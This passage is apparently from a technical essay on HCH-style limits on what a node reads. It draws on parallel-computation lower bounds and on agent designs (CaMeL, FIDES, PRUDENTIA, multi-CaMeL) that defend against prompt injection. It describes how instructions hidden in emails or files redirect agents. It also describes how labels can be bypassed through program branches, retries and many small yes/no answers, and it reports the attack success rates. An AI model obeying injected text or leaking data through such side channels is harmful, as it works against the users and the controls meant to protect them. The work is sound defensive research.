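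With adaptive reads, a machine can simply walk along the cycle. Behnezhad and colleagues write $S = n^\varepsilon$ and repeat three steps:

1. Mark each vertex at random with probability $n^{-\varepsilon/2}$.
2. From each marked vertex, follow the cycle in both directions until another marked vertex appears.
3. Replace each path between marked vertices with a single edge and drop the unmarked ones.

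After about $2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ repetitions, the remaining vertices fit on one machine, which solves the puzzle directly. When $S = \sqrt{n}$, this takes two repetitions. With a billion vertices, the machines mark one vertex in 178, so the first repetition leaves about 5.6 million vertices and the second about 31,600.

In the first pass, each machine starts from about 178 marked vertices and walks about 178 steps each way from each one, for roughly 63,000 reads. This is twice $S$, which the model allows because the cap ignores constant factors. In the second pass, a machine has about one marked vertex and needs about 360 reads. Three rounds of reading, plus some bookkeeping, therefore replace about 30 doublings, and no machine walks the whole cycle.

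In *Parallel Graph Algorithms in Constant Adaptive Rounds* (2020), Behnezhad, Dhulipala and colleagues tested a version of this on pairs of cycles with up to ten billion vertices each. The adaptive version needed one shuffle, the slow step in which machines exchange data in bulk, while a strong method from the older model needed 12 to 27. It was also 3.4 to 9.9 times as fast, though much of that advantage came from special hardware for remote reads. Over an ordinary network connection, it was 1.7 to 2 times as fast. On another graph problem, they imitated adaptive reads in the older model by using one shuffle per read, which took more than 1,000 shuffles and was over 50 times slower than the usual method.

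### The cost of choosing pointers in advance

Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, calculated exactly how much extra reading it takes to choose pointers before seeing what they lead to. The task uses $k$ tables with $m$ entries each, and the entry read in one table gives the position to read in the next. A reader who may request entries in only $d$ batches needs, in the worst case,

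$$(k - d)\,m + d \quad \text{reads, for } 1 \leq d \leq k$$

With ten tables of 1,000 entries, a reader that can make ten separate requests needs ten reads. With nine requests it needs 1,009, because it must read one whole table without knowing which entry matters. With a single request it needs 9,001.

For tasks like this one, nodes that must list all their pointers before opening any would read up to 900 times as much as nodes that choose one pointer at a time. A designer who imposed that rule to keep nodes from following pointers aimlessly would therefore have to set a much higher limit on reads.

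### Reading everything and depending on everything

Suppose each of the billion items is a bit that records whether a test failed, and the question is whether any test failed. In the first round, each of 31,623 machines reads up to 31,623 bits and writes one bit, which is 1 if it found a failure. In the second round, one machine reads these 31,623 bits and answers. If no test failed, changing any one of the billion original bits would have changed the answer, so the answer depends on the whole input even though the machine that gives it has read none of those bits.

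Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang (2017), in *Shuffles and Circuits (On Lower Bounds for Modern Parallel Computation)*, proved that this can't be done in fewer rounds when each machine passively receives at most $s$ bits per round. Any function of $s$ bits is a polynomial of degree at most $s$. A second-round machine works on the outputs of first-round machines, so its output has degree at most $s^2$, and after $r$ rounds the degree is at most $s^r$. The question of whether any of $n$ bits is 1 has degree $n$, so

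$$s^r \geq n, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r \geq \lceil \log_s n \rceil$$

The simpler method of counting the input bits that could reach the last machine can underestimate how many bits the answer depends on, because a missing message also carries information. Roughgarden and colleagues give an example with machines that read two bits each. With fixed connections, at most eight input bits could reach the last machine in three rounds. In their scheme, each machine either sends a 1 or stays silent, and the answer after three rounds depends on nine bits. Likewise, a count of the inputs a node might face has to include the case where an expected reply never comes.

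For the question about failed tests, the bound is exact, and a much tighter cap adds only a few rounds:

| Bits a machine may read per round | Rounds needed for a billion bits |
|---|---|
| 31,623 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 26 | 7 |
| 2 | 30 |

The row for 26 bits matches Christiano's fairly safe figure of 10⁸ possible inputs. A tree of about 40 million nodes, none of which reads more than 26 bits, could therefore answer a question that depends on a billion bits. This works because one bit fully summarizes each group of tests. Roughgarden and colleagues showed that every function can meet the same bound if the number of machines is unlimited, but the number needed may be far too large to build.

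Adaptive reading makes a weaker kind of dependence possible in a single round. Charikar, Ma and Tan (2020), in *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity*, point out that after $S$ adaptive reads, a machine's output can depend on up to $2^S$ locations. For example, a machine could read a 30-bit address and then the bit at that address. It reads only 31 bits, but the address could point to any of about a billion bits, so any of them might decide the answer. In any one run, though, changing a bit other than those 31 would have no effect. In the example with the tests, when none has failed, changing any of the billion bits would change the answer, so the machines must between them read every bit.

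Christiano's security argument is about what a node has read, but whether the node's answer is right also depends on data it hasn't read. If one first-round machine wrongly reports a failure, the final answer may be wrong too, and the last machine can't detect the error from the 31,623 bits it reads.

### Lower bounds and newer results

Charikar and colleagues also proved that smaller adaptive machines still need more rounds to solve the cycle puzzle. The number of rounds has to grow at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many machines there are, which matches the growth in the 2019 algorithm. Their proof represents an $R$-round computation as a polynomial of degree at most $S^{2R}$. For a billion vertices and $S = \sqrt{n}$, though, the constants in their deterministic bound give less than one round, so it doesn't show that the three rounds in the example are necessary.

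The adaptive algorithm is certainly fast, but nobody has proved that every algorithm in the older model needs many more rounds. Chang and Quek (2026) still treat the $\log n$ requirement as a conjecture in *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation*. It has been hard to settle because a proof would also resolve a famous open question about shallow circuits, whether P differs from NC¹. Roughgarden and colleagues showed that this follows from any lower bound that grows faster than $\log_s n$ for a problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

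The 2020 follow-up paper extended the result from cycles to general graphs, finding all connected components in a constant number of rounds. A search starts from every vertex and stops once it has explored $n^{\varepsilon/2}$ vertices, which keeps each machine within its read limit. It also stops if it reaches a vertex with a lower random rank than its starting point. This second rule limits the total number of reads across all searches, which could be far too high even if each search stayed within its own limit. An HCH-style system would also need both kinds of limit, because a cap on each node doesn't control the total amount of computation.

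Another way around the conjecture is to give one machine a much larger memory, roughly proportional to the number of vertices. Chang and Quek note that the older model can then also find connected components in a constant number of rounds. For the cycle puzzle, however, that machine could hold the entire graph. It corresponds to a tree in which one node may read everything, which the cap was meant to prevent.

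### Where the comparison with HCH fails

These machines run a fixed program, so a misleading item can send a machine to the wrong place or make its answer wrong, but it can't change the machine's goal. A person or a language model that follows pointers could be persuaded to pursue a different goal, and whoever writes one message can choose which message it points to next. An attacker could therefore lead a reader through an argument in the most persuasive order, and the budget would limit only the argument's length.

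The cap also has a different purpose. *Adaptive Massively Parallel Algorithms for Cut Problems* (2022) ties the limit on reads and writes to each machine's local memory, and Behnezhad and colleagues modelled it on the older limits on communication. A factor of two hardly matters for these purposes, but it matters a great deal for a cap meant to keep a node's possible histories few enough to review, because doubling the number of reads squares the number of histories. A machine that reads only a tiny fraction of the data can still have far more possible histories than anyone could check. Even if each read returned only one bit, 31,600 reads would allow about 10⁹⁵⁰⁰ histories, compared with Christiano's 10⁸.

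The adaptive algorithms also don't work under a 26-bit cap. In a graph with a billion vertices, naming one vertex takes 30 bits, so a machine couldn't read even one pointer. Meta-execution and Ought's workspaces partly avoid this by giving each node short local labels such as #1, which have meaning only within that node.

The lower bounds carry over to HCH better than the algorithms do. They don't limit what each machine can compute from what it has read, so they also hold if the machine is a brilliant person with unlimited time. If every node passively receives at most $s$ bits, and changing any one of $n$ input bits must change the answer, the tree needs at least $\log_s n$ levels.

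## Software agents that keep untrusted data in unread variables

When a language model handles an email, it receives the user's request and the email's text in the same stream of words, so it may follow an instruction in the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 store the email in a variable instead, so that the model in charge can work with it without reading it.

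The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023 and explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). It uses two models. A privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, such as a function that sends email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It saves its summary of an email under a name, and the planner can ask the system to show the user whatever is stored under that name.

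### CaMeL plans before anything arrives

CaMeL is a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its planner sees the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter then runs. If the user wants to remind Bob of a meeting and Bob's address is in the latest email, the program does three things:

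1. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and accepts only a reply in the form of an email address.
3. It sends the reminder to that address.

The planner finishes its work before the email arrives. It never reads the contents of a variable, so its permissions never have to change. Only the quarantined model reads the email, and its output goes into another variable that the planner doesn't read.

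The quarantined model can still return the wrong address. CaMeL guards against this with labels that follow the data. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and therefore from an untrusted source. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, which might require the recipient of a message to be trusted. If the address fails the check, the system can ask the user to approve it. Willison's original design had no such check.

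Untrusted data can also influence which steps run, since the program may branch on a variable's value. The data can affect which of the planner's branches run but can't add new ones. A program with ten yes/no branches in a row has up to 1,024 routes through it, so the data can pass up to 10 bits into the agent's actions without the planner reading any of it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the planner, given the task of following a file's instructions precisely, wrote a loop with one command for each tool, so the file's contents determined what ran. The policy checks were off in that test.

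Labels therefore have to track these choices as well as the data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a plan for which labels on data alone are not enough. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL, which updates a variable's label when a branch changes the variable but not when the program skips that branch. An unchanged variable can also carry information, as a silent machine did in Roughgarden and colleagues' scheme.

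### FIDES lets the planner read at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that allows its planner to open variables. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read the data. Anything made from several pieces is trusted only if every piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dora may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

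The planner's context also has a label, which covers everything the planner has seen. When a tool returns a result, FIDES hides only the parts that would make this label stricter. For instance, the planner might see the dates and amounts in a list of bank transactions, with a variable name in place of each description.

The planner can read any of these variables with a tool called `inspect`, which adds the text to its context and makes the context untrusted. From then on, the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments, because the planner might be following instructions in that text. The planner can still finish harmless steps and answer the user.

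It can also learn something without reading the text itself. Suppose the user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner fetches the emails, whose contents stay hidden.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and permits only yes or no.
3. It opens this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks for the details in the format that the calendar needs, and leaves the result unopened.
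5. It passes that result to the calendar tool.

The quarantined model can't return anything else in step 2, because the system prevents it from generating text that doesn't fit the permitted type. The planner has still read something from an untrusted source, so a strict policy would block step 5. FIDES therefore adds the type of the answer to its label, so that a policy can make an exception for a yes or no.

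Later designs vary what the planner and its helper can see. The quarantined model in *SPA* (2026) has no memory of the plan and must reply in a format the planner sets. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an agent that prints a protected value gets a row of asterisks, whereas the root of a recursive language model would get the first few thousand characters. *PerMIT* (2026) uses a recursive language model as the quarantined reader because the stored text can be too long for any context window. When PerMIT's planner runs a web search, it receives only an acknowledgement.

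### Counting bits instead of expansions

An answer with $m$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so the limit is 1 bit for a yes or no and 3 bits for a choice among eight options. Free text has no useful limit, since a longer reply can always carry more.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents whose planners can read only numbers, yes/no answers and choices from fixed lists. The formats of these answers show how many bits a useful answer needs. The last column applies the 26-bit limit that corresponds to 10⁸ possible inputs, a number Christiano considers fairly safe.

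| Answer the planner reads | Possible values | Bits at most | Answers within 26 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Yes, no or "could not answer" | 3 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Role of a piece of code in a bug | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Type of bug | 52 | 5.7 | 4 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 for a product review | 121 | 6.9 | 3 |
| Any 64-bit whole number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | 0 |

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't express an instruction. A model that reads a number as a number is probably safe from it, but a 64-bit number can encode eight characters of text, so a budget in bits must also set a range for every number. They do limit the length of lists, so that nobody can encode text in a long series of permitted values.

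A budget in bits is easy to keep. The system starts a counter $b$ at zero and updates it whenever the planner opens an answer:

$$b \leftarrow b + \log_2 m$$

If opening an answer would push $b$ past a limit $B$, the system either refuses to open it, which makes the budget a cap, or opens it and blocks consequential actions from then on. Under this budget, unlike a cap on views, a yes/no answer counts for far less than a page of text.

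Processing the answers before the planner sees them reduces the number of bits it reads. The shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues judges a product by the number of reviews and the medians of two review scores. For 50 reviews, the individual scores carry up to 346 bits. If ordinary code computes the medians, the planner reads only about 9 bits plus the count, and a single dishonest review can barely change the result.

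Without a running total of the bits revealed, small answers can add up to any amount of text. Five yes/no questions can identify one of 32 characters, which covers the alphabet, a space and five punctuation marks. A planner could spell out a 100-word message of about 600 characters with 3,000 questions, and all 1,111 messages in the example tree with about 3.3 million. A 26-bit budget would stop it after five characters. Meta-execution converts its final reply into text in much the same way.

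The type labels in FIDES don't track how much a planner has read in total. When FIDES combines two labels, it keeps the less restricted of the two types, so two yes/no answers combined still count as yes/no. A planner that has opened 3,000 yes/no answers therefore has the same label as one that has opened a single answer. Because the label records only the least restricted type the planner has read, recording the total requires a counter.

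The counter would also have to include refusals and failures. Garby and colleagues point out that whether CaMeL's policy blocks a run is a yes/no answer about the data. The code that retries blocked runs sits outside CaMeL's label tracking, so a secret can leak one bit per retry.

### Unread data in a tree of agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies trees of agents in which a parent treats each child as a tool, and each child treats its parent as its user. The child's reply goes into an unread variable, so a parent can't get around the rule by asking a child to copy out what the child read, as it could in meta-execution. But data can also travel down the tree, which creates a new problem. If the parent's program inserts an unread value into the message for a child, the child's planner reads that value as part of its trusted instructions.

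Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any tree of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data can break CaMeL's rules even when every agent in it follows them. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The child's planner receives the message but no information about the variables except that they exist. The variables keep their labels when they are passed to the child.

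This is close to what an HCH tree with closed pointers would need. A parent can include in its question anything it knew before it read untrusted data, but it has to pass everything else through pointers that the child's planner leaves closed.

### Permission to read, with consequences

FIDES lets the planner read any amount of data instead of capping expansion. When the planner reads something untrusted, the system records this and limits what the planner can do afterwards. This suits jobs in which the planner takes any dangerous steps before it reads untrusted data, or in which there are no dangerous steps. The system also doesn't have to predict how much reading a task will need.

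But it gives the planner a very different incentive from a budget, because the planner loses its permissions at the first expansion and loses nothing more at later ones. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent based on FIDES that has this built in. When PRUDENTIA opens one variable without the user's endorsement, the system opens all the others too, since hiding them no longer helps. A root that held the example tree in 1,111 variables would go from reading none of them to reading all of them in one step.

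A designer can limit the loss of permissions to a subagent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent may use tools until it reads untrusted data, and then the system restricts its tool use. The outer agent can still send a message because it hasn't read the data. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) suggests a similar mode for web browsing, where the agent can see a hidden part of a page but can't, for example, navigate away from it. By default, the agent gets only yes/no answers, numbers, dates and fixed choices about hidden text.

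In HCH, the restriction would have to apply to nodes' replies, since nodes have no bank accounts or email tools. A node that has read risky text might be allowed to answer only yes or no, or its reply might go into a variable, and any node that read the variable would be restricted in the same way. Many nodes could then read freely while only a few bits reached the root.

This would limit the damage a corrupted node can do, but it wouldn't stop the node from being corrupted, which is what Christiano wanted small inputs to do. It also requires someone to know which text is risky. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the model and the tool descriptions. In their tests, they labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. In HCH, a harmful message may come from another copy of the same person, so there would be no outside source to label as untrusted.

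### Security and tasks completed

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, plus attacks hidden in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The percentages below are averages over the four areas, and the attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Planner | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy on | Successful attacks, no policy | Successful attacks, policy on |
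|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every result | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 | 0 |
| Never opens a variable | 46.5% | 45.9% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 | 0 |

The policy stopped every attack even when the planner read everything, but it also stopped half the useful work. Hiding data recovered some of that work. The score for the planner that never opens a variable is too high, because that planner sometimes guessed correctly or got credit for doing nothing. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the planner that reads everything, with the policy on for both. These tests didn't use the restricted answer types, so they don't measure how well a yes/no exception works.

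Later tests of CaMeL also found strong security but low task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 but let some attacks through. On the banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved its completion rate to 37.5% with both models they tried. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also found low completion under FIDES's policy, which it enforced through a different system. Agents completed 33.2% of tasks under that policy and 62.5% under one based on where data came from, while fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either.

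Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies, which separates the effect of hiding data from the effect of the checks. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two by another 0.85 points. On a version of AgentDojo for trees of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even with no defence. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model.

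Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons make the defences look worse than they are. An agent with a policy has to finish without help, while the undefended agent acts as if a person had approved everything it did. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, they found:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
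|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels, nothing hidden | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA is given the policies and must justify opening a variable before doing so. This raised the share of tasks completed without human approval by more than 15 points over FIDES. The security result depends on people never approving a harmful action, and Kolluri et al. and Willison both worry that people who see many requests will approve them without thinking.

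### When the planner must act on the text

The main objection is that some tasks require the agent to follow what a text says. A user may ask an agent to pay the bill in a file, or to work through a to-do list in an email. Costa and colleagues classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing no model to read untrusted text, and another 51 as needing only the quarantined model to do so. In the remaining 20, the right sequence of actions depends on the data. Such tasks make up more than two-fifths of the banking and Slack tasks.

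PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse an email, which changes the email's label to trusted, and then read it without losing any permissions. For a to-do list with ten items, this takes one request instead of ten approvals. But the user has to read the email carefully enough to vouch for it, so endorsement moves the reading from the planner to a person, and nothing limits how much that person reads.

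Garby and colleagues let the planner's program endorse untrusted data, which made some of the file-based banking tasks possible. The attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file said and the file contained a false request. Labels can't prevent this because they record where a text came from, not whether it is true. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded such cases from the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

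The other response is to restrict the answers, which works well when the decision is simple. In Jacob and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, the shopping agent bought the right product 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for an agent that read the reviews. The scheduling agent, which saw only a list of proposed time slots, succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 90%. No attacks succeeded against either of the restricted agents.

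Fixing software was harder. The planner learned the type of bug and the suspicious lines of code but never saw the bug report. A clean model wrote three plans for a fix, and a quarantined judge that had read the report returned the number of the best one, which carries 1.6 bits. With GPT-5.2, the agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs, down from 68.3% when it could read the report. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the format leaving out the explanations in the reports. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that plan first, because software engineering requires them to keep reading results and revising their plans.

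Even the reduced format allows a lot of information by Christiano's standard. In a project with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, naming one file, a first and last line, and the role of that code takes 12 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 35 bits, so a planner limited to 26 bits couldn't learn where a single bug might be.

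## Ways to measure how much of the whole one node receives

A planner limited to 26 bits of input receives very little data, but those bits can depend on every file in a project. Whether the planner has seen a little of the project or all of it therefore depends on the measure. This section distinguishes five measures because they can rank the same nodes in opposite orders.

### Five measures and 1,024 coin tosses

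Suppose the full state of a computation, $X$, is a list of $n$ = 1,024 bits, each set by an independent coin toss. Let $V$ be everything a node receives over its lifetime. One node reads ten of the bits. Another opens none of them and learns only their parity, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.

The simplest measure is the share of items that the node opened. If $O$ is the set of those items,

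$$\text{share opened} = \frac{|O|}{n}$$

This measure is about 1% for the node with ten bits and 0% for the node with the parity. It doesn't count what a node receives through other nodes' answers, and an agent in meta-execution could read a whole tree that way while opening almost none of it.

Counting tokens covers those answers too. If $r_t$ is the text that arrives at step $t$,

$$\text{tokens received} = \sum_t |r_t|$$

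However, a message's length is a poor measure of its content. A child could report the parity as a single digit or in a page of explanation, and the node would learn the same thing about the bits.

Mutual information corrects for this by measuring how far $V$ reduces uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(V; X) = H(X) - H(X \mid V)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Seeing all ten coin tosses gives the node 10 bits, and seeing only their parity gives it 1. The number of bits a restricted answer can carry and the logarithm of the $M^k$ count are both upper limits on the mutual information. Mutual information doesn't show which facts a node learned or whether it can use them. Suppose a node receives all 1,024 bits encrypted with a secret 128-bit key that it doesn't have. It has at least 1,024 − 128 = 896 bits of information about the originals, but in practice it can't work out any of them.

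The number of source items behind a node's input is

$$D = \left|\{\, i : \text{changing } X_i \text{ alone can change } V \,\}\right|$$

$D$ is 10 for the node with ten bits and 1,024 for the node with the parity, since flipping any bit flips the parity. The $\log_s n$ bound on rounds comes from this kind of dependence. $D$ matters for errors, because a mistake in any of the items it counts can reach the node, but it doesn't measure how much the node learns. It can also be far larger over all possible runs than in any single run, as with the machine that read an address and then the bit stored there.

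The last measure is how well the node can reconstruct parts it did not receive. An evaluator asks it to guess items outside $O$ and compares its score with that of a copy that never received $V$:

$$R = \text{accuracy with } V - \text{accuracy without } V$$

The subtraction is necessary because people and models can often guess from general knowledge, as GPT-5 did when it recognised a stew from its description. With coin tosses, accuracy without $V$ is 50%. The node with ten bits and the node with the parity both stay at 50% on bits they haven't read, so $R$ is zero for both. The parity is still useful, because a node that later reads 1,023 of the bits can use it to work out the last one, but questions about one item at a time wouldn't show this.

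A node with a written summary lies between these cases. One summary in the table gives the total number of ones, and the other gives the number of ones in each of 32 equal groups. The node's best guess for a bit is the more common value overall if it has the first summary, or the more common value in that bit's group if it has the second.

| What the node receives | Share opened | Numbers received | Information in bits | Source bits it depends on | Accuracy on unread bits |
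|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the bits | 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The parity | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 50% |
| The total number of ones | 0% | 1 | 6 | 1,024 | 51.2% |
| The number of ones in each group | 0% | 32 | 114 | 1,024 | 57.0% |
| An encrypted copy of every bit | 0% | 1,024 | at least 896 | 1,024 | 50% |

No single number measures global context. The node with the total has less information than the node with ten bits, but it guesses the rest slightly better. The encrypted copy carries the most information in the table but is useless for guessing.

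### Local and global space

In their paper on long-horizon reasoning, Yang and colleagues measure the longest single context (local space) and the sum of all contexts on the stack (global space). Local space measures how much a node has in view at one moment. In their basic model, it also limits lifetime intake. When a node calls a child, it removes only the text of its own request from its context, and the child's answer goes onto the end. The node keeps everything it has received, so its final context is at least as long as its lifetime intake.

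This stops being true once a system summarises contexts and empties them, because local space then stays small however much the node takes in.

To measure a node's share of the whole, it is better to divide by the total text across all calls, which Yang and colleagues call trajectory length, than by global space, which counts only the contexts that are still open. For example, suppose each node in the tree of 1,111 messages collects its ten children's 100-word answers one after another before writing its own, and the questions are left out. The longest context, or local space, reaches 1,100 words. Global space peaks at 2,900 words, when the root and one of its children each hold nine answers and a grandchild is finishing its own. Dividing local space by global space gives 38%, but the nodes write 111,100 words in total, of which the root receives 1,000, or about 1%.

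The original input should be counted separately from other nodes' work. In one variant of the model, every call below the root receives the original prompt as a fixed prefix, so each node has the entire input however little it receives of the other nodes' work. A small model trained with this variant to decide whether logic puzzles have a solution was right on 95% of the medium-difficulty puzzles, where guessing would score 50%. This is good evidence that nodes can work without each other's notes, but every node had the whole puzzle.

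### What a model observes at each step

Local space measures the length of what a node sees but not its content. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues describe the content with an observation function, $\Pi$. If $x_t$ is the complete record of the computation after $t$ steps, then $\Pi(x_t)$ is the text the model reads before it writes the next token. For an ordinary model, $\Pi(x) = x$. For a recursive model, $\Pi$ replays all the calls and returns in the record and keeps only the active context. Sliding windows, search tools and automatic summaries correspond to other choices of $\Pi$. The function must satisfy $\Pi(\Pi(x)) = \Pi(x)$, so applying it again to the visible text leaves that text unchanged.

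The function describes single moments, but lifetime intake follows from it. If $T_v$ is the set of steps at which node $v$ is active, then everything that node has ever had in view is

$$V_v = \big(\Pi(x_t)\big)_{t \in T_v}$$

Anyone with the record can compute this list, remove repeats and the node's own writing, and count the remaining messages and tokens. Summarising doesn't distort the count, because earlier views stay in the list after the node has lost them.

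The function also defines "hidden" exactly. If $\Pi(x) = \Pi(x')$, the records $x$ and $x'$ can differ only in parts that are hidden from the model at that step, so a model that reads only $\Pi(x)$ must respond identically to both. Yang and colleagues call this invariance. One test for it is to change something that should be hidden and check whether the node's output changes.

### Estimating the information in a summary

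Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for real documents, because that would require the probability of every possible text. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate it for systems in which a small model summarises a document for a larger one. They take $N$ documents and draw $M$ summaries of each. For each summary $z_{ij}$, they compare its probability given its own document $x_i$ with its average probability over all the documents:

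$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(z_{ij} \mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z_{ij} \mid x_l)}$$

A vague summary such as "the patient received treatment" fits every medical record about equally well, so the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. A summary that fits only its own document has a ratio close to $N$.

The estimate is useful for comparing summarisers. A Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as a version with 1.5 billion, and its summaries were 4.6 times as concise. The total information therefore grew only about 1.2 times, and most of the gain in bits per token came from shorter summaries. On a set of web pages, the model that read the summaries also tended to predict the right answer better when they conveyed more information (the correlation between information and prediction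 error was −0.84).

It is much less useful for measuring how much of a document survives. Since the ratio can't exceed $N$, the estimate can't exceed $\log N$. Three of the five datasets used 20 documents, which gives a ceiling of 4.3 bits. On a set of 20 long patient records, the largest Qwen and Gemma models reached that ceiling. But 4.3 bits is only enough to identify which record a summary came from, so a summary containing only the patient's name could score as well. To confirm that the node in the coin example holds 10 bits, an evaluator would need at least 1,024 versions of the full state. For the summary with 32 group counts, the evaluator would need about 10³⁴ versions.

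A high score doesn't mean that a summary is accurate, either, because a summary can identify its document perfectly and still mislead the node that reads it. He and colleagues describe a patient whose heart disease dated from 1989, while the summary said 1995. Wrong answers of this kind made up 36% of the summarisers' errors.

### Groups in which each agent holds a piece

Other researchers test whether agents who each hold different information can reach an answer that requires all of it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people: up a hill, through a tunnel to a town, or over a bridge to a city. All four know the same seven facts, which make the hill look like a bad choice. Each also has one fact that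 the others lack: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking that truck. An agent needs all four of these separate facts to see that the bridge and the tunnel are both unsafe.

Each agent starts with 8 of the 11 facts, or 73%. Almost no design in the earlier sections would allow a node that large a share, yet it leaves the agents doing worse than random. On three tasks of this kind, agents running GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before they talked and 23.3% afterwards. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly 73.3% of the time. Groups of people went from 12.5% to 38.5%, and people with all the facts scored 60.4%. The share of items opened doesn't show that the three facts each agent lacks are the ones that decide the question.

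Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, groups scored 30.1% and single agents with complete information scored 80.7%. Part of this gap is by design, because most of the tasks came from an automatic process that kept only those GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The design doesn't explain why discussion helped so little, but another experiment does. When Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in the first round on 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so discussion had failed mainly because the facts never reached them.

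*Consilience* (2026), a follow-up, concludes that adding agents or rounds doesn't guarantee better results, and cites an analysis of human groups that spent far more time on facts everyone already knew than on facts only some members knew. More structure did help. GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks rose to 80.0% when Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. A parent in an HCH tree has a similar difficulty, because it can't ask for a fact it doesn't know exists, and a child with a small view may not realise that its fact matters.

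Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, found that an agent that receives all the data may still fail to solve the task. They split the data for 30 computing tasks among up to 100 agents, who all had to submit the correct answer. Three open models from 2025 succeeded in 36.9%, 16.9% and 8.2% of cases. Larger groups also face harder tasks, because each added agent brings more data, so the researchers gave all the data to a single agent for comparison. On the hardest tasks with 50 agents' worth of data, a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26.7% of the time and the group of 50 never did.

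Because Liu and colleagues logged every message, they could separate failures to receive data from failures to use it. In 37.2% of the runs they analysed, agents answered too early. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In 28.6% of the runs, the agents had received all the data and still got the answer wrong. Some runs had both problems.

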